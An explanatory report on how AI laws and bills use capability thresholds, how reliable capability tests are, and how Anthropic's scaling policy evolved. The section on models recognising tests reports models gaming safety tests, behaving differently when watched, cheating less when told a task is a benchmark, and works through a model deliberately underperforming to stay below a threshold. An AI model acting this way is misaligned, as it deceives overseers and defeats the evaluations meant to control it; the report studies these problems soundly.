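Among enacted laws, the European Union's AI Act relies most on capability to decide what it covers. Its stricter rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if training used more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting this condition or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, meaning the kind of large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause.

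The Commission can also designate a model that falls below 10²⁵ operations, using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. These include the number of weights, the size and quality of the training data, the amount of computing, the kinds of input and output the model handles, and the number of users. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The criteria also include benchmarks and evaluations, particularly of how well the model adapts to new tasks, how autonomously it acts and what tools it can use, but the Annex sets no score that decides whether a model is designated.

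American legislators have generally set the threshold ten times higher. SB 1047 started with 10²⁶ operations, and an amendment added a second condition, that the computing had to cost at least $100 million. The amendment was a response to the worry that, as computing became cheaper, the law would cover ordinary models. If the cost of an operation halved, a developer could perform twice as many before the law applied.

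SB 53, which California enacted in 2025, keeps the 10²⁶ threshold and drops the cost condition. Its fuller duties apply only to "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including their affiliates' revenue. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, uses the same two figures. Illinois has since enacted SB 315, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three laws as measures on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

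The leading federal bill moved towards using developers' spending as a trigger. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft that would have covered only developers with revenue above $50 million (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). The bill they introduced in July, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), instead covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. It adds duties in two tiers. Developers count as "large" if, over the previous three years, they had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For "very large" developers, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

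Because each tier requires a company to meet both a spending and a revenue condition, a laboratory that had spent $8 billion but earned only $40 million would not count as large. The spending-based trigger that Ball and Ramakrishnan suggested would have covered it. The broad definition of spending includes security and evaluation, so testing its models more thoroughly moves a company slightly closer to the stricter tiers.

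A more serious weakness of the July text is that it lets a new Under Secretary of Commerce raise the compute and money thresholds but not lower them. The official must set them where they best separate dangerous developers from harmless ones, taking account of more efficient methods. But greater efficiency is a reason to lower a compute threshold, because a smaller training run can then produce the same ability. The AI Act lets the Commission amend its threshold in either direction as methods and hardware improve.

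### What developers have to assess

Capability plays a larger part once the law applies to a developer. The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, and to reduce the risks they find. The EU's Code of Practice, which is voluntary and which companies can use to show compliance, goes further. Companies that sign its safety chapter must define risk tiers in terms of model capabilities, including at least one tier the model has not yet reached. They must then decide whether the risk is acceptable, allowing a margin for error, and may go ahead with development or release only if it is.

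This is close to working back from an acceptable risk, with the company choosing the limit. The Code requires the company to explain its choice to the Commission's AI Office, which can question that choice.

SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required developers to write a safety plan, test for the risk of "critical harm" and take reasonable care to avoid it. Critical harm meant mass casualties or more than $500 million of damage. The bill would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm, but it did not specify a test or a passing score.

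The Carnegie Endowment observed in July 2025 that later state bills put more weight on disclosure and less on liability. The RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed also banned the release of models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but amendments removed the ban. California and New York now require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that describes the thresholds they use to decide whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around this kind of rule.

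The FRONTIER Act's July text would place a similar requirement on large developers and make them review their assessment results before deciding whether to release a model or use it internally. The Under Secretary would set minimum standards for the frameworks. A very large developer would also have to hire an independent verification organization, a private body with a government licence, to judge whether its precautions are good enough.

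To get a licence under the bill, a verifier must tell the government which benchmarks and other methods it plans to use and how it will keep them up to date. It can lose the licence if new technology makes its methods obsolete. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organization that promotes independent verification, defended this flexibility in a statement that Capitol Releases published. In his view, AI is hard to measure and develops too fast for legislators to write perfect rules and leave them unchanged.

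The verifier's standard is peculiar, however, because it allows a model to be more dangerous if it is more beneficial. The July text treats precautions as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of each. Suppose a model had a 5% chance of causing a trillion-dollar disaster, which is an expected loss of $50 billion. The precautions would be acceptable if the model brought benefits worth $100 billion, but not if it brought only $40 billion. A fixed risk threshold, such as the one Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung proposed, would treat the two cases alike.

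### When the government may step in

An emergency power has to work even when no test exists for the danger, so the FRONTIER Act ties it to a finding about harm. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by giving help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

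According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the Secretary of Commerce may suspend the model's development, release or internal use if such a risk is present or impending. A provisional order lasts 45 days. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding. Each order must state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary must justify the order if the developer challenges it. A verifier that sees an imminent catastrophic risk must report it to the Secretary within 72 hours. A bad test result could therefore lead quickly to a halt, but only if an official orders one.

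Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on November 19, Targeted News Service reported. The July version would have prevented states from imposing their own duties on the same subjects, and its main targets were SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. According to Hashim and colleagues, the revised bill leaves stronger state laws in place. It still relies on private verifiers and sets no binding federal safety standards.

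Anthropic drafted a bill with a similar limit on government power. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), drawing on a confidential draft that Politico obtained, reported that the government could block a model only if it threatened more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. These figures resemble the FRONTIER Act's definition. Even with specific figures, officials would still have to estimate what a model might do, and they would probably rely on capability tests.

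The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced in December, would require developers to get approval before each release, so the government would not have to prove an emergency to stop one. Like the FRONTIER Act, it would leave the testing to independent verifiers.

The draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Of the three bills, this one comes closest to a legal duty that depends on a capability test, although officials would still have to write the standards after the law passed.

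The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues note that these limits, along with required levels of human oversight, could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. A limit on growth would be hard to enforce with benchmark scores, whose units are uneven, or with METR's time horizons, which are imprecise for the best models. Under the draft, CAISI could instead limit the inputs to development, such as computing power, which is much easier to measure. A separate proposal, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would have CAISI track how well AI systems carry out AI research, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides.

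All of these tests need people to run them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on another proposal, warned that a testing requirement works only to the extent that CAISI's staff and tools can keep up with new releases. It suggested that, with only about five frontier laboratories to test, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors. That favours the SAFE AI Act's design over the other two bills', provided that Congress pays for the evaluators.

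The table leaves out SB 315, and for the FRONTIER Act it describes the July version.

| Law or bill | What decides who is covered | Where capability enters |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the Commission | Coverage, the developer's assessment and official intervention |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | More than 10²⁶ operations costing at least $100 million | The developer's assessment and the ban on unreasonably risky releases |
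| SB 53 and RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations, with fuller duties above $500 million in revenue | Thresholds in the developer's own framework |
| FRONTIER Act | More than 10²⁶ operations, with further duties set by revenue and spending | The developer's thresholds, the verifier's assessment and emergency orders |
| MONITOR Act | Developers of advanced models | Assessment and approval before release |
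| SAFE AI Act draft | Developers of advanced models | Government tests, safety standards and limits on growth |

### The White House's testing arrangements

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2, 2026, set up a voluntary system in which developers work with federal agencies on national security assessments. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing before release. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) describes the system as one for reviewing "new frontier AI models". That phrase identifies models by how new and advanced they are, rather than by a number of operations or a test score. A sharp boundary is less necessary in a voluntary system, because companies can stay outside it without breaking the law.

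The arrangements have since become firmer. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors, a requirement that applies to companies rather than to particular models. They also describe the MONITOR Act's licensing system as effectively a formal version of what the administration already does. Developers therefore have less freedom in practice than the executive order's rejection of licensing suggests.

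### Has any law tied a duty to a capability test?

None of the European, Californian and New York laws described here works like the water-plant example, in which a cut-off score on a named test automatically triggers a duty. But at least one law does make a duty depend on measured capability.

The AI Act lets officials weigh test results before imposing a duty in two situations. The Commission can use benchmark results to help bring a model under the stricter rules, even if its training used fewer than 10²⁵ operations. It can also evaluate a model itself and, if the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, require the developer to reduce that risk. Because both decisions depend on officials' judgment, a developer can't know in advance exactly which score would trigger a duty.

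California's SB 53 works less directly, by holding large developers to their own frameworks. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to apply stronger security to any model that passes a certain test of weapons knowledge. If it releases such a model without that security, it violates SB 53, and the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. This makes the if-then commitment a legal duty, even though no legislator chose the test. But the developer can weaken the promise before the model is ready if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

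The federal government has come close to acting on a model's capabilities under a law written for something else. In June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring export licences for its Mythos and Fable models. Mills reports that the letter followed the discovery that users could get around the models' safeguards, and that the United States had never before applied export controls directly to model weights. The Office of Rep. Lieu instead attributes the letter to the models' hacking abilities, and calls the use of export law awkward. Both explanations could be true, because weak safeguards matter most on a model that can do serious harm. But such a letter binds only the company that receives it, so a rival with an equally capable model would have no such duty until the department wrote to it too.

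## Can tests show that a threshold has been crossed?

However a law determines which developers it covers, someone usually still has to judge what a model can do. Biology is a good case for examining whether people can make that judgement reliably, because Anthropic has tried and has described the difficulties.

### When models pass the quick tests

By early 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the biology tests that its staff could run quickly and easily. This left the company unable to argue convincingly either that the risk was low or that it was high. Karnofsky called this the "grey zone". In February, Anthropic (2026) called it a "zone of ambiguity" and blamed the immature science of evaluation.

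As Karnofsky's primer had warned, question sets could not show that a model had the dangerous ability. Anthropic had also supported an extensive laboratory trial, which was more realistic, but found the results ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the end.

Anthropic did not name the trial, but it was probably Active Site's 2025 trial, whose result forecasters had tried to predict. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported that trial the same month. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic helped to found, paid for part of it, and the paper thanks several Anthropic employees for their help.

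### The laboratory trial

Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to a group that could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the filters that normally stop dangerous biology conversations. The other 76 could use the internet with AI tools blocked.

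Participants worked alone on five tasks that used harmless substitutes to imitate making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had safety training and a four-hour lesson in using AI, but nobody taught them the laboratory techniques. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced each sample.

The main measure was completion of the three central tasks, which four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) achieved. With so few successes, the result gives little information about the effect of AI. The 95% confidence interval runs from a cut of about three-quarters in the chance of success to an increase of 2.6 times. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

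Other measures suggested a small benefit. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. At 21 of the 22 steps that staff tracked, a larger share of the AI group completed the step. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks after the fact, they estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range makes a very large effect unlikely for the models and users in the trial.

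The trial still doesn't show which side of a threshold the models are on. Karnofsky's example of a tripwire was a chance of success above 10% for a novice with AI help. Four successes among 77 people are consistent with a true rate from about 2% to 13%, so the trial could not have shown whether the models were above that threshold even if the tasks had perfectly represented making a weapon. The tasks were also easier than making a weapon in some ways, since participants did not have to obtain materials or equip a laboratory.

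The trial began with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 came out while participants were still working. Hong and colleagues let participants switch to new models as they appeared, which kept the trial more current but means the result reflects a mixture of models. They warned against treating the result as an estimate of the worst that leading models could do. The paper is dated February 18, 2026, almost six months after the last session, and by then Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6.

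### Large gains on a computer, smaller ones in a laboratory

Novices gain much more from AI when the task is done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The study's figure of a 4.16-fold improvement is a ratio of odds; accuracy itself rose about 3.5-fold. On one coding task, the average score was 0.778 with AI and 0.167 without. The exception was a benchmark of long virology questions, where novices scored 0.534 with AI and 0.582 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

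Hong and colleagues suggest why such gains might shrink in the laboratory. Experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, and novices often can't spot a bad answer or ask a better question, as an expert can. Some laboratory skills are also easier to learn by watching, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. As the weeks passed, people in the AI group came to think AI had helped them less, while people without it became more convinced it would have helped.

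A test of novices also covers only one kind of danger. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the testing and safety report published with the models, uses two biological and chemical thresholds. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. In September 2026, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The company no longer disputes the lower threshold, so the ambiguity is now about CB-2.

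Anthropic tests for CB-2 by tracking how much its models help specialists. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November. In an exercise with two research scenarios, 13 of 16 participants in one and 14 of 16 in the other said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. But no report from these exercises has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model was poor at identifying which ideas were new.

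How alarming this evidence looks depends on the measure. The time saved nearly doubled between two models, but the plans remained mostly unworkable. The estimates of time saved also rely on guesses about what would have happened without the model, which a control group would measure directly.

### When chance decides

Suppose a rule applies to any model that answers at least 60 of 100 test questions correctly, and a model's true success rate is 55%. If each question is an independent try, the chance that the model reaches 60 anyway is

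P(*X* ≥ 60) = Σ C(100, *k*) × 0.55ᵏ × 0.45¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = 60 to 100, ≈ 0.18

The model therefore sets off a false alarm almost one time in five. A score of exactly 60% is weak evidence by itself, because its 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 69%.

Two common features of real testing make false alarms more likely. Questions are often related, so a model that gets one right tends to get similar ones right too. If the 100 questions came in 20 groups of five, and the model always got a whole group right or wrong, the test would contain only 20 independent tries, and the chance of a false alarm would rise to about 41%. Developers also test many versions of a model during training. If five equally able versions took the test and their results were independent, the chance that at least one would reach 60 is about 64%.

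Adding questions reduces the false alarm rate, which falls to about 2.5% with 400 independent questions and a cut-off of 240. Chance affects realistic tests most because they are much harder to enlarge. A multiple-choice test can easily include 400 questions, but participants in the laboratory trial were asked for up to 156 hours each.

### Better tools, same model

A longer test does nothing about poor elicitation. Imagine that a developer gives a model one attempt at each of 100 problems, and it solves 30. The cut-off is 60, so the developer decides that the model is safe to release. A few months later, someone writes a program that lets the model try each problem three times and keeps any answer that works. If the attempts are independent, the model now solves

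1 − 0.7³ = 0.657

or about 66% of the problems. It has crossed the threshold with the same weights.

But retries don't always help so much. A model could also score 30% on a single attempt because it can never solve half of the problems and solves each of the others 60% of the time. With three attempts it would reach 0.5 × (1 − 0.4³), or about 47%, and stay below the line. The developer can't tell from the first score which case applies. Running repeated attempts can reveal this, but it costs more and doesn't show how the model would perform with tools that nobody has invented yet.

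techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps, remains a key factor in what AI can do. Models become more useful for biological design when they have a search engine or can run code. The specialists who worked with Mythos 5.2 had significant trouble with the product and its tools, and Anthropic said that this did not necessarily reflect the model's ability. If the trouble came from the software around the model, an update to that software could improve the next result without any change to the model.

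How people use the models can also affect a trial's result. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to analyse. But people who used the models more, or uploaded more images, did no better on the one task with enough successes to check, so light use doesn't clearly mean that the trial underestimated AI. Participants may have needed more skill at asking questions, which they could acquire later.

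A rule can require a new test whenever tools improve a lot, but someone still has to decide how much improvement counts. Open Philanthropy listed this as one of the open questions when it invited proposals for better capability evaluations in early 2025.

### Running out of hard tests

In the same call, Open Philanthropy said that capability evaluations were not on track to do what if-then commitments required of them. It said that tests for dangerous abilities were too easy or too far removed from the actual danger, that nobody understood how abilities grow or relate to one another, and that outside evaluators had too little access to models.

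LAB-Bench, a set of biology research tasks, illustrates the first complaint. Open Philanthropy cited a result in which a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched or beat people in two of five categories. Scores on other benchmarks were also rising fast. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the best model score rose from 56% to 87.7%, while people with doctorates averaged 69.7%. Leading models scored under 2% on FrontierMath when it appeared, and OpenAI's o3 later reached 25%. Part of that gain came from using far more computing on each question, so the gain reflects better elicitation as well as a better model.

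Tests need to be relevant to catastrophic harm as well as difficult. Cybench's hacking competition tasks include some that take people days, but they don't directly test whether a model can find the most valuable unknown software flaws. Open Philanthropy wanted tasks that are a real bottleneck to causing a catastrophe and are hard even for the best experts. Success on such tasks would be compelling evidence that a model could cause serious harm. Most existing tests couldn't provide that evidence.

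Testing has improved in some ways. A trial with 153 people over eight weeks was a large advance on earlier public studies of hands-on laboratory work, which were pilots with ten or fewer participants or covered only short tasks. Outside evaluators also have more access than before. METR had ten business days with Mythos 5.1 and could read its reasoning before Anthropic published the model's system card on September 1, 2026.

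The supply of hard tests has not kept up with the best models. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model can do. The same shortage makes METR's time horizons very imprecise for the best models. METR still judged Mythos 5 unlikely to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the model sometimes misread subtle instructions and made poor choices about which measures of success to pursue. Judging a model by the kind of mistakes it makes is reasonable, but it is hard to write into a law as a cut-off score.

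### Models that recognise a test

All of these calculations assume that a model behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it, and that assumption is getting weaker. In a December 2026 post, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that several properties that help people oversee AI systems are weakening. In the technical report behind the post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they had anticipated.

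*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, says that Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of the runs of one pre-release test. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its thoughts. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models' awareness of tests rose from almost nothing to near the American level within a few months.

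A model's awareness of being tested matters mainly if it changes how the model behaves. In Anthropic's audits, this awareness shaped a substantive choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the system card gives almost no indication of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

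Two experiments measured the effect directly. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment with a task that invites cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when told that the task belonged to a benchmark of AI behaviour. Fable 5.1's rate hardly changed, falling from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers a single task.

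The other experiment, OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but explaining the test's purpose raised its score substantially if the explanation was correct and lowered it substantially if it was wrong. A model may therefore get a misleading score because it has guessed the test's purpose wrongly, without any intention to deceive.

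These studies concern how models tend to behave, and none of them shows a model hiding a dangerous ability. But a test could miss that a capability threshold has been crossed if a model deliberately did badly. Suppose a model could answer 70% of the questions in a test but fails a quarter of those on purpose. Its expected score is 52.5%. With a cut-off of 60%, it would score too low about 92% of the time on the 100-question test and almost always on a 1,000-question test, because adding questions reduces errors due to chance but doesn't correct for deliberate failures.

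Testers can look for signs of this in a model's written reasoning, which is one reason AISI's findings matter. Anthropic considers it unlikely that its models have strong hidden capabilities, but its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the limitations of its analysis that such capabilities may be stronger, and awareness of tests more common, than the company believes.

### Acting early and paying for false alarms

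The simplest response to all these errors is to set the cut-off below the level of ability that people fear. In the water-plant example, this nearly eliminated misses but caused so many false alarms that sceptics no longer supported the rule. The 100-question test has the same problem. If the cut-off drops from 60 to 50, the model with a true rate of 55% triggers the rule 87% of the time instead of 18%.

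The burden of caution has been tolerable for Anthropic so far. It applied stricter protections against biological misuse before it knew whether they were necessary, and they proved feasible. Users bear some of the burden. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin against misuse in hacking and accepted that its filters would continue to block some harmless requests. That margin is in the filters rather than the capability test, but it has the same kind of drawback.

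When a company adopts safeguards as a precaution, without showing that a threshold has been crossed, it is harder to persuade others to do the same. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would give it evidence to convince governments and rival companies to act too, but its own uncertainty weakened its case. A company can choose to protect itself against a danger it can't demonstrate, but a legislature that wants to impose the same duty on everyone will face opponents who ask for evidence of the danger.

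### Judging several kinds of evidence together

A developer can also avoid relying on any single test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes a set of biological evaluations. Anthropic decided that the model had not reached CB-2 because it differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept the earlier model below the threshold, so one lucky score would not have changed the decision.

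The benefit of running several tests depends on how their results are combined. If three independent tests each have an 18% chance of a false alarm and any one of them can trigger the rule, the overall chance of a false alarm rises to about 45%. Requiring at least two to agree lowers it to about 9%, but then at least two tests must also detect a dangerous model. Requiring agreement helps much less when the tests share a flaw, such as poor elicitation.

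Anthropic has not published a rule of this kind for CB-2. Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews system cards, agrees that Mythos 5.2 does not reach CB-2, but complains that such judgements are based on "vibes" and asks what number would have triggered the threshold. The complaint is fair, because without a number an outsider can't tell whether a developer has weighed the evidence honestly or changed the threshold. The August *Risk Report* also records changes to the thresholds for novel weapons and for automated AI research, which makes comparisons over time even harder.

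A measurement can be too imprecise to show whether a threshold has been crossed. When Anthropic assessed Opus 5.5, it said its internal measures did not show that AI had caused a sustained doubling in the pace of its AI development. According to Mowshowitz, METR later estimated the acceleration at about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic should have treated Mythos 5.2 as crossing its threshold for automated research. But METR's estimate is too close to 2, and its range too wide, to show whether the pace has doubled.

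### Who runs the tests

Outside evaluators have less reason than the developer to find a model safe, and can compare companies. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the institute's tests of more than 30 leading systems. But an outsider needs the developer's help to test an unreleased model, and may come to depend on the developer's evidence.

METR (2026) ran a few tests of its own on Mythos 5.1, but based its assessment mainly on background trends and information from Anthropic, which included scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. This gave METR a much broader picture than ten days of testing could, but it also meant that a mistake in Anthropic's elicitation could carry over into METR's conclusion.

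The arrangement also limits METR's independence because Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. The agreement was unpaid, however, which removes one financial motive. The delay in publication is another problem. METR (2026) recorded its observations on Mythos 5.2 on September 23 and published them on November 9. By then, METR had completed a broader assessment of Anthropic using much more internal information, and it referred readers to that assessment instead.

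### Keeping the questions secret

A model that has seen the test questions during training may score well without having the ability being tested. Open Philanthropy therefore wanted benchmark builders to hold back a representative set of questions and compare scores on the hidden and published sets. It noted that OpenAI already had access to FrontierMath when it reported o3's score of 25%. This access makes the score harder to interpret, though it doesn't show that the score was inflated.

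Hidden questions protect developers from some false alarms, but chance can still affect the result. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 published questions right and 58 of 100 hidden ones. If the threshold is 60, the model crosses it only on the published set. Even if both sets were equally hard and the model had seen neither, a gap at least this large would appear about 8% of the time. A larger hidden set would make the comparison more reliable, but it would require writing more questions that nobody else can use.

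Keeping the questions secret also makes a result harder to challenge. If a test score could delay a product, its developer would want to see the questions and check the answer key, and the public would want to know whether the test was relevant to the danger. A regulator could publish each set of questions after using it, but would then need a new set of the same difficulty for the next model.

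## Do governments and companies act when a threshold is reached?

A reliable test is of little use if the people who see the result don't act on it. The two legislators could agree on a conditional rule only because they assumed someone would enforce it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) has tested that assumption inside a company for longer than any other framework. In government, the closest thing to a test came in Washington in 2026.

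### What Anthropic expected in 2023

When Anthropic published the first RSP in September 2023, language models did little more than chat. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and a model with certain abilities required the safeguards of the next level. Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined, because the models that would need them were several generations away.

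Anthropic expected the policy to work in four ways. Its own staff would hurry to build safeguards, because the company could not train or launch models without them. Other companies would adopt similar policies, which might later become industry standards or law. When a model reached an important threshold, Anthropic would apply the safeguards itself and use its evidence to press other companies and governments to do the same. Anthropic hoped governments would see the danger and help by the time models needed protection that no single company could provide.

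Karnofsky says a voluntary pause was never a major part of his hopes. He wanted companies' existing practices to serve as a minimum for regulation if politicians became worried enough. Otherwise, those practices might be the best anyone could get.

Many readers thought the commitment was stronger than this, and they had some reason to. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called the RSP "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The exception was in a footnote. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, traces how that exception changed. In 2023, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was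 imminent. The 2024 version extended the exception to cases where any developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said that in that case it would put significant effort into persuading the US government to act.

### The threshold that Anthropic acted on

In May 2025, Anthropic switched on stricter protections, called ASL-3 safeguards. The main new one was a set of classifiers that check what users ask and what the model answers, and block dangerous material about chemical and biological weapons.

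Karnofsky believes that without something very like the RSP, Anthropic's models would not have become so resistant to jailbreaks, the tricks people use to get around a model's safeguards. Besides inventing filters to stop jailbreaks, the company needed engineers to build them into the product and keep them fast and cheap. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked and decide who deserved an exemption. Partners that offered Anthropic's models on their own platforms had to run the same filters. Many of these people had other priorities and their own ideas about what was dangerous, and a published goal that the leadership supported got them to cooperate.

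This is fairly good evidence that a threshold can change what a company does, even when the company isn't sure its model has crossed it. But the account comes from someone who helped run the policy, and we can't observe what Anthropic would have done without one. Karnofsky is also unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

The hope that other companies would follow also partly came true. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, and by early 2026 Williams and Freund counted eleven companies besides Anthropic that had done so. Some also added filters for biological weapons. But publishing a framework costs much less than delaying a product, so the count is weak evidence of how many of the eleven would act if reaching a threshold required an expensive response.

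The RSP's effect on security was more mixed. Anthropic put a lot of work into limiting how fast data can leave its systems, which makes it harder for a thief to copy a model's weights. Karnofsky considers this a reasonable bet, but worries that the focus on weights took attention away from duller improvements that would protect against many kinds of attack.

People also disagreed about what ASL-3 security required. Some believed that even a skilled employee with authorized access should be unable to steal the weights. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on May 14, 2025, excluded all sophisticated insiders from the standard, whereas the previous version had explicitly excluded only those compromised by a state. Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a jailbreak than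 from theft. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic narrowed the requirement in the same month that it began applying it, without having to persuade anyone outside the company, as it would have if the requirement had been in a statute.

### Why the implied promise to pause was hard to keep

The next thresholds required protection against hackers working for states, and Karnofsky saw no way to build that in time without something close to a pause. In his account, preparation for ASL-4 lacked the urgency and focus of the earlier work. Anthropic could try projects that were unlikely to succeed and would probably waste resources, or it could improve security gradually and hope not to need the full protection soon.

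Anthropic's policy would require it to slow down or stop if it declared that a model had crossed the next threshold. Karnofsky expected this to damage the company badly and bring the public little benefit, so he felt great pressure to conclude that models lacked the dangerous abilities and that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result.

Any rule that lets developers judge their own models gives them a reason to read ambiguous test results as safe. Many results are ambiguous, and the more a developer stands to lose from crossing a threshold, the stronger that reason becomes. Karnofsky's remedy was to remove the consequence of crossing it. Another would be to keep the consequence and have someone outside the company judge the results, which would require a regulator or a strong system of auditors.

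In February 2026, Anthropic said it had rewritten the policy because its tests were too ambiguous to make a strong public case for action, the political climate was hostile to regulation, and the higher requirements would be very hard for a company to meet alone. RAND had described its top security standard, meant to stop the most capable states, as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have made compliance easy by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely, but said this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

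Anthropic also argued that if it stopped while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. People often describe this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would prefer that all sides hold back but nobody dares to go first. Karnofsky thinks this description is too hopeful, because some companies not far behind the leaders would welcome a rival's pause as an opportunity. He also expects most people to treat a pause as a false alarm while the evidence of danger is ambiguous.

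Version 3.0 separated what Anthropic would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. The company would keep its ASL-3 protections, publish a Risk Report every three to six months, and grade its own progress on the goals in a published Frontier Safety Roadmap. Stronger measures, such as security against theft by states, became recommendations for the industry. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards that it could lower if its rivals did less. It now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if its rivals do more or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic did not remove any safeguard already in place.

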